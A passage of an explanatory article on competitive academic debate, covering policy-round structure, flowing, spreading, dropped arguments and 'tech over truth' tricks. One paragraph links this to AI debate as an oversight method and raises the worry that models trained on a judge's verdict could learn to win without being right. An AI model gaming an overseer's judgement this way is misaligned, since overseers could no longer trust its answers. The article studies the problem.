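# Competitive Debate Judging and the Problem of Technique Beating Truth

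## What is competitive academic debate, and how is a winner chosen?

Competitive academic debate is a contest in which students argue for and against a set statement in timed speeches, and a judge names the winner. Schools and universities send teams to tournaments, where each team meets several opponents and the teams with the best records advance to knockout rounds. The largest organiser of these contests in American schools serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026). American universities have had their own championship, the National Debate Tournament, since 1947, when cadets at the West Point military academy organised the first one.

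Debate comes in several formats. Policy debate is an American format for two teams of two. It relies heavily on quoted evidence and keeps the same topic for a whole year. It helps to understand this format first because speaking very fast, winning on arguments the other team left unanswered, and tailoring cases to individual judges all became common there.

### A policy round from start to finish

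The statement that debaters argue over is called the resolution. NFHS (2026), the federation of American state high school associations, announced the resolution for 2026–27: "The United States federal government should establish national health insurance in the United States." Debate organisations chose it over a topic on nuclear weapons by 23 votes to 8.

One team, the affirmative, must support the resolution, and the other, the negative, must oppose it. The affirmative usually offers a plan, meaning one specific version of national health insurance, and argues that present policy will not solve some problem, that the plan would, and that good things would follow. The negative can attack any of those steps. It can also argue that the plan would cause some harm (a disadvantage), that there is a better alternative (a counterplan), that the plan rests on flawed assumptions (a critique), or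 that the plan falls outside the resolution (topicality). Topicality alone can decide a round, so an affirmative with an excellent policy can lose over the meaning of a word in the resolution.

Both teams support their claims by reading cards aloud. A card is a quotation from a published source, with a citation and a one-line summary.

The two teams give eight speeches in total. They present their arguments in the first four, called constructives, and debate those arguments in the last four, called rebuttals. High school speech times come from the association's manual, and college times come from the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026).

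| Speech | High school | College | Usual job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Presents the plan and its benefits from a prepared script |
| First negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Opens the negative's main arguments |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Answers all of them |
| Second negative constructive | 8 min | 9 min | Develops some of the negative's arguments |
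| First negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Develops others |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Answers both of the speeches just before it |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Narrows to the few arguments the negative hopes to win on |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 min | 6 min | Answers those and closes the debate |

A three-minute cross-examination follows each constructive, bringing the total to 64 minutes in high school and 72 in college. Each team also gets eight minutes of preparation time in high school and ten in college, which it can use between speeches as it likes.

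In the middle of the table, two negative speeches come back to back. In high school, this means the negative speaks for 13 minutes and one affirmative speaker then has five minutes to reply. In college, the figures are 15 and six. The affirmative gets the first and last speeches in exchange, but the short reply time still gives its speaker an obvious reason to talk faster. Policy debaters do talk faster, and they call it spreading.

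Cross-examination, which lasts three minutes, is the only part of the round in which opponents speak to each other directly. The National Forensic League's *Competition Events Guide*, an older handbook from the same association under its former name, gives its purposes as clearing up obscure points, exposing factual errors or unsupported assertions, and winning damaging admissions. The guide adds that an exchange loses value unless a debater uses it in a later speech.

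### The flow

Nobody can remember an hour of argument in full, so judges and debaters take notes called a flow. They give each speech its own column and write each answer beside the argument it answers. They also use heavy shorthand, such as "DA" for a disadvantage and "CP" for a counterplan.

In this invented example, written without abbreviations, the negative argues that national health insurance would lengthen waiting times, and the flow records that argument across four speeches.

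| First negative constructive | Second affirmative constructive | Second negative constructive | First affirmative rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan insures everyone, but the number of doctors stays the same. Waits grow and patients die waiting. | Uninsured people already fill emergency rooms, so demand barely rises. | Emergency rooms do not offer check-ups or planned surgery. Newly insured people will want both. | Check-ups catch illness early and save doctors' time later. |
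| | The plan takes ten years to phase in, so medical schools can catch up. | *(nothing)* | They never answered the phase-in. Supply catches up, so nobody dies waiting. |

On the upper line, the teams still disagree, and the judge must decide which side argued better. On the lower line, suppose that the first negative rebuttal also fails to address the ten-year phase-in. The affirmative's claim is now a dropped argument, one that the other side had the chance to answer and did not, and most policy judges will treat it as conceded. Neither team has discussed whether American medical schools could train enough doctors in ten years. A judge who is a health economist and thinks they plainly could not has no place to record that on the flow.

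### The ballot

After the last speech, the judge fills in a ballot. At the National Debate Tournament, the ballot must name either the affirmative or the negative as the sole winner, so the judge cannot declare a draw or record that neither side proved its case. A narrow win counts the same as a decisive one. In a preliminary round, the judge must submit the ballot within two hours and 45 minutes of the official starting time. If the judge misses that deadline, a coin toss decides the winner, and the result is final.

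The judge also scores each debater with speaker points, which tournaments use for seeding and individual awards. On the National Speech & Debate Association's filled-in sample *Policy Debate Ballot*, points run from 18 to 30 and the judge ranks the four speakers. The ballot also has a box for a "low-point win", so a judge can officially give the round to the team with fewer speaker points.

The specimen also illustrates how a judge might explain a decision. The imaginary judge votes negative because two disadvantages had weakened the affirmative's claimed benefits. The judge compares the arguments each team still had at the end, without saying whether the policy would be a good idea. But the judge also examines one of the affirmative's cards closely and complains that it describes a few isolated incidents and does not support the team's broad claim. So a judge who works from the flow can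 still read the evidence and mark it down.

Schools supply most of the judges. A college that enters the National Debate Tournament must provide 13 rounds of judging for each team, from people who have already judged at least nine rounds on that year's topic and have published an account of how they judge. Most are coaches or former debaters. In the knockout rounds, panels of judges decide by majority vote, and they are not always unanimous. The negative won the final of the first tournament by three votes to two, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020).

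### Other formats

Three other types of debate matter for the comparison. Lincoln-Douglas is one-on-one and concerns values. Public forum is a shorter team event for a general audience. In parliamentary debate, the topic changes every round, and speakers have only minutes to prepare.

| Format | Who debates | Topic | Longest speech | Evidence and audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two against two | One policy question all year | 8 min (9 in college) | Many quoted cards; often specialist judges |
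| Lincoln-Douglas (high school) | One against one | A question of values; changes during the year | 7 min | Philosophy, the student's own analysis, some quoted authority |
| Public forum | Two against two | Changes during the year | 4 min | Evidence allowed, formal plans and counterplans banned; pitched at ordinary citizens |
| Parliamentary | Two against two, or four teams of two in the British version | New for each round | About 7 min in the British version | Little or no quoted evidence |

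Public forum also opens every round with a coin toss. The winner chooses either a side or a place in the speaking order, and the opponents make the other choice. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, debaters should be clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge", in effect a juror.

Parliamentary debate has an American and a British branch. At one American tournament, teams must be in the room and ready to speak 20 minutes after an official announces the topic, according to the Sunset Cliffs Classic's *NPDA Parliamentary Debate* (2024). The British version usually allows 15 minutes. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) keeps the authoritative manual for the British branch.

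### Why a verdict does not settle the topic

Students have to argue both sides of a question, whatever they believe. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules require this of every policy team, and the organisers of the 1947 championship already expected teams to come ready for either side. When two college teams that met in the early rounds meet again in the knockout rounds, they must swap sides. A strong pair may therefore argue for national health insurance in one round and against it in the next, and win both.

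A verdict is a judgement about who debated better. Judges in neighbouring rooms vote opposite ways on the same resolution because different people are arguing it. If verdicts tracked the merits of the resolution, one side should win in nearly every room. Even if one side won most of the debates at a tournament, the reason would be hard to identify, since the order of speeches could favour a side just as the facts could.

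The National Speech & Debate Association's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot* says that because debaters cannot choose their side, judges should consider only the arguments made in the debate, ignoring their own opinions and any arguments they would have made in the debaters' place. *Judges' Guideline* (Schut, 2007) gives the same advice to judges of British parliamentary debate. For example, a judge who opposes the death penalty may not vote against the team defending it merely because that team "did not persuade" the judge, but must assess the quality of its argument.

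This is a good rule of fairness, since a student should not lose for having drawn the unpopular side. But "quality of argument" is not wholly separate from truth. The Lincoln-Douglas form describes the better debater as the one who, on the whole, proves a side "more valid as a general principle", which sounds a lot like being right. Under the instruction, the judge must decide who proved more based only on what the debaters presented.

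### What "truth" can mean in a round

Whether the United States should have national health insurance is partly a question of values and has no agreed correct answer. Complaints that technique beats truth make more sense when applied to individual claims within a speech. For example, a debater might read a card in which a researcher estimates how many Americans die each year from lack of insurance, then conclude that the plan would save them all.

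Factual accuracy is whether the number is right. Fidelity to the source is whether the researcher wrote it and meant it as the debater presents it. Whether the conclusion follows is a separate question. Even if the number is correct and the quotation honest, the inference could fail, because some of those people might have died with insurance too, or the plan might miss some of them.

Debate organisations police these very unevenly. The National Speech & Debate Association has detailed rules on fidelity to sources. It forbids distortion, such as cutting the word "not" from a quotation, and "non-existent evidence", which includes a card whose original the debater cannot produce. It forbids clipping, where a debater claims to have read a whole passage after skipping parts of it. It also forbids passing off as an author's own opinion a view that the author described only to refute. Any of these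 costs the team the round, and distorted or non-existent evidence can mean disqualification from the tournament. (A team that stops the round to make a formal accusation and turns out to be wrong loses instead.)

There is no comparable penalty for faithfully quoting an author who is mistaken, or for drawing a bad inference from a good source. These are treated as ordinary arguments, and opponents have to catch the errors in the time they have. If they don't, the errors may well stand.

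### Learning to satisfy the measure

Goodhart's law, as popularly worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Similarly, a school whose future depends on examination results will teach to the examination, and its marks will rise faster than its pupils' understanding.

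In debate, the measure is the ballot. Teachers wanted students to research, reason and speak well, and a judge's decision was a reasonable sign of those skills, but competitors want the decision itself. They practise for years with coaches, and judges give them written reasons for each decision, so they quickly learn what wins. In the sample policy ballot, the judge urges the losing team to answer every one of its opponents' remaining arguments next time, even where it has no cards to answer them with. This is sound advice for winning a round, whether or not those arguments were any good. Measuring how far such lessons have separated winning from accuracy requires evidence, because the size of the gap can't be derived from the law alone.

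The same worry applies to AI debate, a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two models argue for rival answers before a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, and the verdict can serve as their training reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to oversee systems whose work they cannot check unaided, in the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. Student debate offers decades of experience with contestants who train to win a judge's vote. One large difference is that AI debate is useful only if the side with the right answer tends to win, while nobody relies on a student debate judge to find out whether the country should have national health insurance.

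## Why do policy debaters speak so fast?

Debate speeches have a time limit but no word limit, so a debater who speaks faster can make more arguments and answer more of the opponents' arguments. Both are advantages because unanswered arguments usually count as conceded. Spreading means speaking fast enough to make more arguments than the opponents have time to answer.

### Thirteen minutes against five

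The pressure is worst for the first affirmative rebuttal, which in high school has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of negative speeches.

A public speaking textbook, Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*, puts normal adult speech at roughly 120 to 150 words a minute. Language Log (2007), a blog by linguists, gives an average of about 174 for about 4,700 recorded American speakers. A fast policy debater can reach 350. The table compares how many words each side can speak at 150 and at 350 words a minute.

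| Negative's pace (words a minute) | Affirmative's pace (words a minute) | Negative's words in 13 minutes | Affirmative's words in 5 minutes | Negative words per affirmative word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 1,950 | 750 | 2.6 |
| 350 | 150 | 4,550 | 750 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 350 | 1,950 | 1,750 | 1.1 |
| 350 | 350 | 4,550 | 1,750 | 2.6 |

If both teams speak at the same pace, slow or fast, the negative has 2.6 words for every affirmative word. So neither team gains when both speed up, but a team gains a lot by speeding up alone and is in trouble if it stays slow against fast opponents. David Cheshier, then director of debate at Georgia State University, described a "tragedy of the commons" effect in a 2003 column for debaters, in which speaking faster often helps the individual debater and no individual judge has a direct interest in slowing debates down.

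Word counts are a crude measure because a short answer can defeat a long argument. They also don't reflect one of the negative's advantages. The negative can open with ten separate arguments, see which ones the affirmative answered worst, and drop the rest with little penalty. The affirmative has to answer them all because it can't know in advance which ones the negative will keep.

Cheshier estimated that the second affirmative constructive normally has to cover five or six major arguments, but might have to cover fifteen against a fast team. That speech lasts eight minutes in high school. At 150 words a minute, a debater has 200 words for each of six arguments but only 80 for each of fifteen. At 350 words a minute, the debater has about 187 words for each of the fifteen. The affirmative therefore has to more than double its speed to answer each argument about as fully as before.

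The final of the 2012 National Debate Tournament shows how much one fast speech can hold. According to Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012), an essay by the former debate director Justin Eckstein, the first negative speaker used nine minutes to argue that the plan fell outside the resolution, present two critiques and two counterplans, and then attack the affirmative's case directly. Alongside the counterplans, the speaker warned that the plan would use up political influence President Obama needed for a bill on trade with Russia. If the affirmative failed to answer that warning, its plan would, for the purposes of the debate, lead to a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

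Speed doesn't guarantee a win. Cheshier told readers that they were not losing simply because their opponents talked faster. Fast opponents exposed poor preparation, Cheshier argued, and a noticeably slower team could do well by giving its four best answers instead of fifteen. A 1979 study also did not confirm that faster speakers had more success at tournaments. The arithmetic explains why debaters have an incentive to speak fast, but it doesn't show how often speed decides rounds.

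### From 200 words a minute to 318

Complaints about fast debaters are older than the National Debate Tournament. *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020), a post on the debate coaching blog The 3NR, traces them to a 1918 article by Chas F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. Another post on the blog argues that for as long as debates have had strict time limits, debaters have spoken as fast as their audiences would tolerate. If so, an explanation of the later rise in speed has to cover why judges came to tolerate so much more of it, as well as why debaters sped up.

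Bill Southworth, a coach at the University of Redlands, compiled speaking rates for the finals of the National Debate Tournament. His essay for the tournament's fiftieth anniversary in 1996, *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, put the rate at over 200 words a minute in 1949 and 318 by 1990. These were the best college teams in the country, so we can't infer from their rates how fast an ordinary debater spoke.

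The amount of evidence debaters read grew much faster than their speaking speed. In the 1969 final, Harvard read 32 quotations and Houston read 30, for a total of 62. Southworth, who debated at that tournament, remembered thinking the final was big, fast and furious. Four years later, each team in the final read about twice as many quotations. In the 1984 final, between Dartmouth and Louisville, the total was 192. Two of the short rebuttals in that round contained 26 quotations between them, more than all four debaters had read in either the 1949 or the 1952 final.

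By 1990, finalists were speaking about 60% faster than in 1949 but reading seven times as many quotations. Faster delivery alone can't account for that increase, so debaters must also have spent more of each speech reading evidence, used shorter quotations, or both. Southworth thought evidence had become the focus of speaking time.

Nobody knows who started fast speaking in policy debate. Some people credit David Seikel and Mike Miller, the Houston team that lost the 1969 final, but Miller said the practice was a couple of years older than their success, as Sounding Out! reports. Time limits may have led debaters to speed up without any one person inventing the practice.

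Broader topics and new technology also played a part. The coach George Ziegelmueller first attended the tournament in 1958, when most teams carried their evidence in one long file box or a small briefcase. Teams that year debated a narrow topic, whether the law should forbid employers to require union membership. In *The National Debate Tournament*, he dated the rapid growth in evidence to the adoption of much broader topics, such as giving the federal government more freedom to investigate and prosecute crime. A broad topic permits many plans, and the negative needs evidence to read against each. Mimeographs, photocopiers and later computer searches made that evidence easier to collect and carry to tournaments.

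It's less clear what happened to speed after 1990. Cheshier insisted in 2003 that debate was no faster than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2012, Sounding Out! gave a top speed of 400 words a minute and described debaters as much faster than those of the 1960s. Both could be right, since 400 is a top speed and most of the rise may have come before the 1980s. There is no series of measurements like Southworth's for the later finals, so the difference between 318 and 400 isn't good evidence of a trend.

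### Judges start reading the evidence

When Southworth was a student, judges did not read evidence after a debate. By his second year as a judge he was reading many quotations before deciding, and by 1975 nearly every judge was reading some. He attributed the change to arguments that had come to depend on many sources at once rather than on single examples. Cards became still more important once debaters recognised that they could help them after the speeches were over. When tournaments began asking teams which judges they preferred, teams looked for "post debate readers".

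This is one coach's recollection, but the dates help show what came first. The number of quotations had already doubled between the 1969 and 1973 finals, before nearly all judges were reading evidence, so judges did not start the growth by themselves. More likely, judges began reading because there was more evidence, and their reading then encouraged debaters to bring more.

Judges' practice of reading cards after the round also removed much of the penalty for being unclear. *Orality Masquerade* (Mitchell, 1990) describes how a debater states a card's one-line summary and then races through the quotation. The judge hears the summary, ticks it on the flow, and asks to see the card after the round. Many judges would admit the card because of the tick, even if they had barely understood the quotation, so a debater gained very little by slowing down to let them absorb it. In Mitchell's view,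 this encouraged debaters to "hover near the outer limits of comprehensibility".

Mitchell also thought that judges had too little time to think during speeches. A judge who paused over a striking argument might miss the next several, and arguments missing from the flow did not count. Debaters could also leave the judge to compare the evidence. They often said that their cards were much better and that the judge should read them after the round, without giving any reason why the cards were better.

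Mitchell proposed a modest remedy in which judges, in the first round of every tournament, would not call for any cards and would count only evidence they had understood and remembered. Some coaches feared that debaters would then exaggerate their own cards and misdescribe their opponents', since nobody would check. This objection is serious because a judge who reads a card can discover that it does not support the claim, as the imaginary judge on the sample ballot did.

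Mitchell replied that judges should discount any boast about a card they could not remember hearing. That would stop a debater from praising a card nobody understood, but it would do less about a clear, memorable card that was misleading because it lacked context. The practice that excused mumbling was therefore also one of the few checks on what debaters claimed their sources showed.

### Speech documents

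In his 1996 essay, Southworth wondered whether debaters might one day send their arguments and evidence to the judge and the other team by computer, and asked who would then need to talk. College debate went paperless during the 2010s, according to the National Debate Tournament. Debaters now put the material they intend to read in a file called a speech document, which they send to the other team and often to the judge.

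Some debaters neglected their notes even before this. Harens (2003) complained that cross-examination usually opened with a request for a copy of the first affirmative speech, and that negative teams failed to flow about half the time. The new files made the habit easier. *The Changing Face of Paperless*, a University of Georgia post by a coach and judge written about two and a half years into the experiment, describes high school teams that prepared their answers only from the other side's document, then spent cross-examination asking which cards the speaker had actually read. The post expresses astonishment at how many debates were decided by dropped arguments and blames poor note-taking.

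Debaters may miss more arguments when they have the text in front of them, because a document sent before a speech contains what the speaker planned to read. The speaker may skip parts of it, and it may leave out analytics, the arguments that debaters make in their own words without a card.

Some judges also began taking their notes from the document when the pandemic moved tournaments to Zoom, where cheap equipment and poor connections garbled fast speech. A coach who writes under the name Truf reports that the practice kept spreading after most students returned to debating in person. It goes further than the reading Mitchell described, because a judge who reads along may not need to hear even the one-line summaries, which a judge who calls for cards at the end still has to hear during the speech.

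The other team usually doesn't know whether the judge is reading along or relying on the speech. If a speaker is so unclear that the opponents cannot make out an argument, a judge who is only listening probably missed it too, and the opponents can safely move on. But if the judge is reading along, the opponents have dropped an argument. Truf observes that debaters often play safe and answer the document, including arguments that the speaker never read aloud. Other debaters exploit this by leaving a crucial argument out of the document, hoping that opponents who are reading will not hear it.

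Truf does not object to judges reading along if everyone knows about it, and asks them to disclose in advance how they take notes. On NFHS's *Judge Paradigm Preferences Sheet* (2025), judges can tick boxes to indicate how teams should share evidence, whether they allow reading during speeches, and whether they will read cards only when decisive, upon a challenge, or rarely. Some judges refuse to read along. One judge in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements, tells debaters that making the speech understandable is their job, and that the judge will look at their documents only after the round, to check something or because the content of a card has become an issue.

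### Can listeners follow it?

Most untrained listeners can't follow speech this fast. In *Speed in L/D*, the Maryland coach Rusty McCrady complained in 2000 that he had found a Lincoln-Douglas case read at over 200 words a minute nearly impossible to take notes on. He compared it with a trial where he had served on the jury and the prosecutor had spoken slowly enough for every juror to follow. The only effective uses he could think of for very fast speech outside debate were auctions and the disclaimers at the end of commercials.

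Even specialists have struggled to follow the speeches without the documents. For years, a journal of the American Forensic Association printed a transcript of each National Debate Tournament final. Its editor stopped after the 1985 final because transcribing the debates had become too difficult. A 1988 attempt to revive the transcripts lasted only a few years because, according to the National Debate Tournament, almost nobody could decipher the tapes accurately. Judges probably had an easier task, since they heard the debaters in person and could ask for the cards.

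The closest laboratory research is on recorded lectures. *Learning in double time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) tested viewers' comprehension of lecture videos played at different speeds, both immediately and a week later. Comprehension fell very little at one and a half times or double the normal speed, but declined beyond that. If a lecturer normally speaks at 150 words a minute, double speed is 300, and a debate speech at 350 is fast enough for comprehension to suffer. If the lecturer speaks at 174 words a minute, double speed is almost 350, so the same speech is close to the speed at which comprehension starts to decline.

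Other research is less favorable to fast speech. A meta-analysis of 24 lecture-speed studies found that the harm to test performance grew as playback got faster, according to IFLScience's *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* gives 270 words a minute as a pace beyond which comprehension should suffer. It also raises the possibility that students who take notes on a sped-up lecture will miss important information, a problem that could also affect debate judges because they have to take notes throughout.

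A live debater is also harder to understand than a recording sped up to the same rate. Software can shorten every sound evenly. But people who talk fast run sounds together and sometimes leave them out, which makes natural fast speech harder to process, as *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* explains. The lecture experiments may therefore make fast debate look easier to follow than it is.

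Debate judges, however, have had a lot of practice. Gabay, Karni and Banai (2017) started from the premise that practice can substantially improve speech perception, even in adults. In *The perceptual learning of time-compressed speech*, they trained adults on speeded-up sentences and tested whether they could write them down. *Training of ultra-fast speech comprehension induces functional reorganization of the central-visual system* describes a more extreme case, in which six people, most with impaired vision, trained for about six months to understand speech at 18 syllables a second. That is roughly twice the pace of a 350-word-a-minute speech, assuming about one and a half syllables a word. Four improved by around 70 percentage points, while the other two gained much less or nothing.

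An experienced judge could therefore plausibly catch most of what a clear, fast debater says. Judges also know the year's topic and the usual arguments, which should help. But the training experiments measured whether people could recognise the words. A judge also has to decide whether a quotation supports the debater's conclusion, and fast speech leaves little time for that.

Some judges who cannot follow a speech do not admit it. McCrady disagreed with the judges who could keep up, but he respected them. He was more troubled by those who could not keep up but refused to penalise the speaker, and instead gave credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage. Truf points out that young judges have a particular reason to keep quiet, because they fear that one missed argument will damage their reputation among current debaters.

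The other team can't easily object either. Cheshier warned that general complaints about speed sound like whining, and that the speaker's partner can claim to have understood every word. He recommended telling the judge that an argument was incomprehensible, refusing to answer it, and accepting the loss if the judge votes on it anyway. In years of giving this advice, he had never seen a student brave enough to follow it.

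### What speed offers in return

Defenders of speed can point out that both teams have the same clock and the same freedom to talk fast. As the table showed, when two teams speak equally fast, neither gets more words than the other, just as when both speak equally slowly. A coach from the Northwestern debate programme, quoted by Cheshier, had no patience with debaters who complained, saying that the necessary skills were not that hard to master and that they should do the drills.

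But students who compete under the same rules do not all get the same training. The 3NR recommends a passage from *The Topeka School*, a 2019 novel by the former high school debate star Ben Lerner, as the best description of fast debate. Lerner's debaters spend hours reading with a pen between their teeth, which makes the tongue work harder. They also practise reading evidence backwards, so that trying to understand it will not slow them down. A student without a coach may not know these drills exist. Reading backwards is also a strange exercise for an activity meant to teach reasoning, because it trains students to speak without understanding what they say.

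The better defence is that fast debate requires more research and lets students test more arguments. In 1948, three leading coaches each named the worst fault of the debaters of their day: inadequate research, repeated assertions without proof, and sweeping conclusions from insufficient evidence. Southworth remarked that nobody could still accuse finalists of lacking support for their claims, and thought the coaches would have been proud of modern debaters' research skills and depth of knowledge. He was less sure they would have liked the delivery. Mitchell similarly believed that debate taught students to think well but left most of them poor at speaking persuasively.

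When debaters read more evidence in a round, each piece can get less scrutiny. A judge who gave one minute to each of the 192 quotations in the 1984 final would need more than three hours. In a preliminary round at today's National Debate Tournament, the ballot is due 165 minutes after the official start, and speeches, cross-examinations and preparation take up to 92 of those minutes. The judge therefore has to choose which cards to read and will naturally choose those the debaters disputed, so a bad card that nobody challenged could easily go unnoticed. Sounding Out! argues that debaters also lack the time to assess the credibility of every piece of evidence, and so treat a source as important mainly when it might help them win or lose. Sometimes they look for an obscure argument to beat a more probable one, because the other side is less likely to have an answer ready.

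The third coach's complaint, about sweeping conclusions, also still applies. In Lerner's novel, a debater argues that a plan would overburden family courts, leading to civil collapse and then nuclear war. The trade-bill argument in the real 2012 final also ended in nuclear war. A debater can read a card for every step of such a chain, and an affirmative speaker with five minutes left may not have time to question every card.

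## Why does an unanswered argument count as true?

The judge assumes that an argument is true until the other team answers it, a rule textbooks call the burden of rejoinder or the burden of rebuttal. If the other team never answers, the argument stands at the end of the round. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, quotes the rule from R. E. Edwards's textbook *Competitive Debate* (2008), which gives it as the reason the flow matters so much in policy debate.

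Jacobs traces the rule to ordinary conversation. Speakers expect others to accept a remark unless somebody objects, so a silent listener appears to agree. In debate, a debater who does not want to be bound by an opponent's claim has a duty to challenge it and say why.

Coaches also needed a way to make the two sides engage with each other. In early college contests, students often recited memorised speeches, and according to a 1910 textbook, the teams hardly ever argued over the same proposition. If debaters lose every point they don't answer, they have a strong reason to listen to the other side.

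The rule also spares judges from deciding questions they know nothing about. A judge who studied history can't find out between speeches whether American medical schools could train enough doctors in ten years, but can see whether the negative answered the point. *General Debate Judge Guide*, a set of instructions for tournament judges, tells them to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it, because pointing out errors is the opponents' job. It gives the same instruction for arguments the opponents answered poorly.

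Counting an unanswered argument as true assumes that silence means agreement. In conversation a listener can usually speak up, but a debater who says nothing may have run out of time or missed something. *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a talk by a former debater whom some ranked in the top 20 in American high schools, describes opponents who objected to the speaker's team using the word "reservation". Their card was about the phrase "off the reservation", which is often derogatory, but they had shrunk "off the" on the page and highlighted only "reservation". The speaker's team didn't notice, and on a flow, failing to notice looks the same as agreeing.

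Jacobs thinks that debaters with enough competence, motivation and time would pursue an argument until neither side had anything left to say, and that the flow of such a debate would not be misleading. Student debaters have plenty of motivation but are much shorter on time.

### Two versions of the rule

In the invented round on national health insurance, the negative did not answer the affirmative's claim that the plan takes ten years to phase in, so medical schools can catch up. A strict judge records that the supply of doctors will catch up and nobody will die waiting. A judge who applies a weaker version of the rule accepts the claim only as far as the affirmative supported it. The affirmative gave a reason to think medical schools would have time to expand, but no reason to think they would have the money or the teachers. For this judge, the negative's argument about waiting times loses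 only some of its force.

Debaters call the strict approach "tech over truth", with "tech" short for technique. *Tech and Truth* (Engel, 2021) describes the extreme case as a judge who treats any conceded argument as true, with any implication, even if it is obviously wrong. A judge at the opposite extreme may ignore a conceded argument because it seems false, and may use one argument to answer another even though the debaters never made the connection. Some judges announce their preference. One entry in *Judge Philosophies* begins its summary for parliamentary debaters with "Tech over truth".

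The textbooks are close to the strict version but leave judges some room. In Jacobs's account, debaters have a duty to make claims that a reasonable judge would accept if nobody objected, but opponents have to enforce that duty, and if they say nothing, the judge presumes the claim was adequate. Edwards's glossary, however, gives the judge only "the right" to treat an unanswered argument as accepted, not an obligation. The National Forensic League's handbook told Lincoln-Douglas judges to decide on the central questions of the resolution and not on insignificant dropped arguments.

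Some judges do apply the weaker version. Ethos Debate, a coaching company, published a debater's account of losing 2–1 to an opponent who had ignored several direct responses. Each response was a headline and one sentence of reasoning, delivered in about 15 seconds, which was too little to sway the round. Ethos Debate's *Guidelines to Dropped Arguments Part 1* advises debaters to repeat their reasoning and use the drop as additional support, and never to say that they win a point solely because the other side dropped it.

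Courts are a useful comparison because they also hear two opposing sides and have rules about unanswered arguments. Garner, in *Argument Talk*, asked several experienced advocates about them. Jonathan Massey, who won the National Debate Tournament in 1985, began a legal career by telling judges what the other side had failed to rebut. It never seemed to help, and courts would come up with better arguments than Massey's opponents had made. Massey eventually concluded that judges cared about getting the decision right, since a mistaken ruling becomes a precedent and affects people outside the case. A debate judge's mistake about the supply of doctors has neither effect.

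Lawyers still can't safely ignore their opponents. Courts routinely refuse to hear an argument first raised in a reply brief, and they may treat an unanswered allegation of fact as a concession. But Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, told Garner that a court might call a claim "uncontested" without calling it "conceded", and that a side may choose to say little or nothing when its opponent has the burden of proof and has clearly not met it. David Coale, the 1990 debate champion, gave an example from Texas law, where a defendant can lose by failing to answer allegations about the service of legal papers, but only if those allegations were correct in every detail.

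### Short arguments, hidden claims and tricks

If a judge treats every unanswered claim as fully true, a claim's quality matters only when an opponent answers it. Debaters can then win with bad arguments that their opponents fail to answer.

One method is to make many arguments that take less time to state than to answer. The former debater in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* used to argue that communication is impossible because a speaker needs confirmation that the message arrived, that confirmation needs its own confirmation, and so on endlessly, so the judge should vote negative. The debater never expected to win on this argument. It took 30 seconds to read at speed, and a confused opponent might spend a minute on it, which is a fifth of a high school rebuttal. A good team could reply in five seconds that people obviously can communicate, and gain 25 seconds. The argument worked on opponents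 who couldn't tell whether it would turn into something serious later. Combined with spreading, a handful of these arguments can use up most of an opponent's speech.

Another method is to hide the important claim inside a longer argument. The same debater often read a critique based on psychoanalysis, in which one sentence mentioned the "death drive", a repetitious enjoyment of failing to get what one says one wants. The debater said of this sentence that "if they miss it, then they lose the entire debate." In a later speech, the debater made it the whole case, arguing that the opponents had conceded the death drive and therefore enjoyed failing at their goals, so they did not really want to save the world and should lose for hypocrisy.

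Debate's rule against new arguments in rebuttals should prevent ambushes like this, but the sentence about the death drive was in an earlier speech, so the debater who read it could present the later explanation as a development of an old argument. The opponents had missed their chance to answer it. According to Jacobs, debaters held arguments back in a similar way a century ago, when each side had a total amount of time to divide as it liked. Affirmative teams would open with a minimal case and overwhelm the negative at the end. By the 1920s this had become annoying enough that organisers limited the length of each speech.

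Lincoln-Douglas debaters have developed a family of such arguments, called tricks. A trick is a short, often technical claim that can win the round by itself if the opponent misses it. Some, called "aprioris", purport to settle the resolution by logic or definition before anyone weighs its merits. Others, called "spikes", are placed in an early speech to block the opponent's later arguments, often by setting a rule for the debate.

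In Engel's example of a spike, the affirmative argues that it should choose the framework, the moral standard by which the judge compares arguments. The affirmative points out that the negative has seven minutes to attack its framework, and that it then has four minutes to reply before the negative speaks for another six. Suppose the affirmative's framework counts only violations of individual rights, and the negative spends its seven minutes showing that the affirmative's position would cause deaths. If the negative never answered the spike, a strict judge may have to disregard all seven minutes.

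The speech times in the spike are accurate. Engel objects that they don't support the conclusion, because an imbalance in speaking time could equally justify any other favour to the affirmative, and the debater never explains why it should be this one. Other tricks are plainly false. In Engel's example, an affirmative plan has the "USFG", short for the United States federal government, give up its nuclear weapons. The negative claims that the letters stand for the United States Facetors Guild, which cannot carry out the plan, and asks the judge to vote negative. A judge who always puts technique above truth would have to do so if the affirmative forgot to answer the claim.

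### How a 0.1% chance becomes 8 million deaths

Policy debaters often compare impacts by multiplying how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is. Suppose the affirmative's plan would certainly save 10,000 lives. The negative argues that the plan would create a 0.1% chance of a war that kills all 8 billion people, and the affirmative does not answer the argument. A 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths counts as 8 million deaths, so on these figures the plan kills 800 times as many people as it saves.

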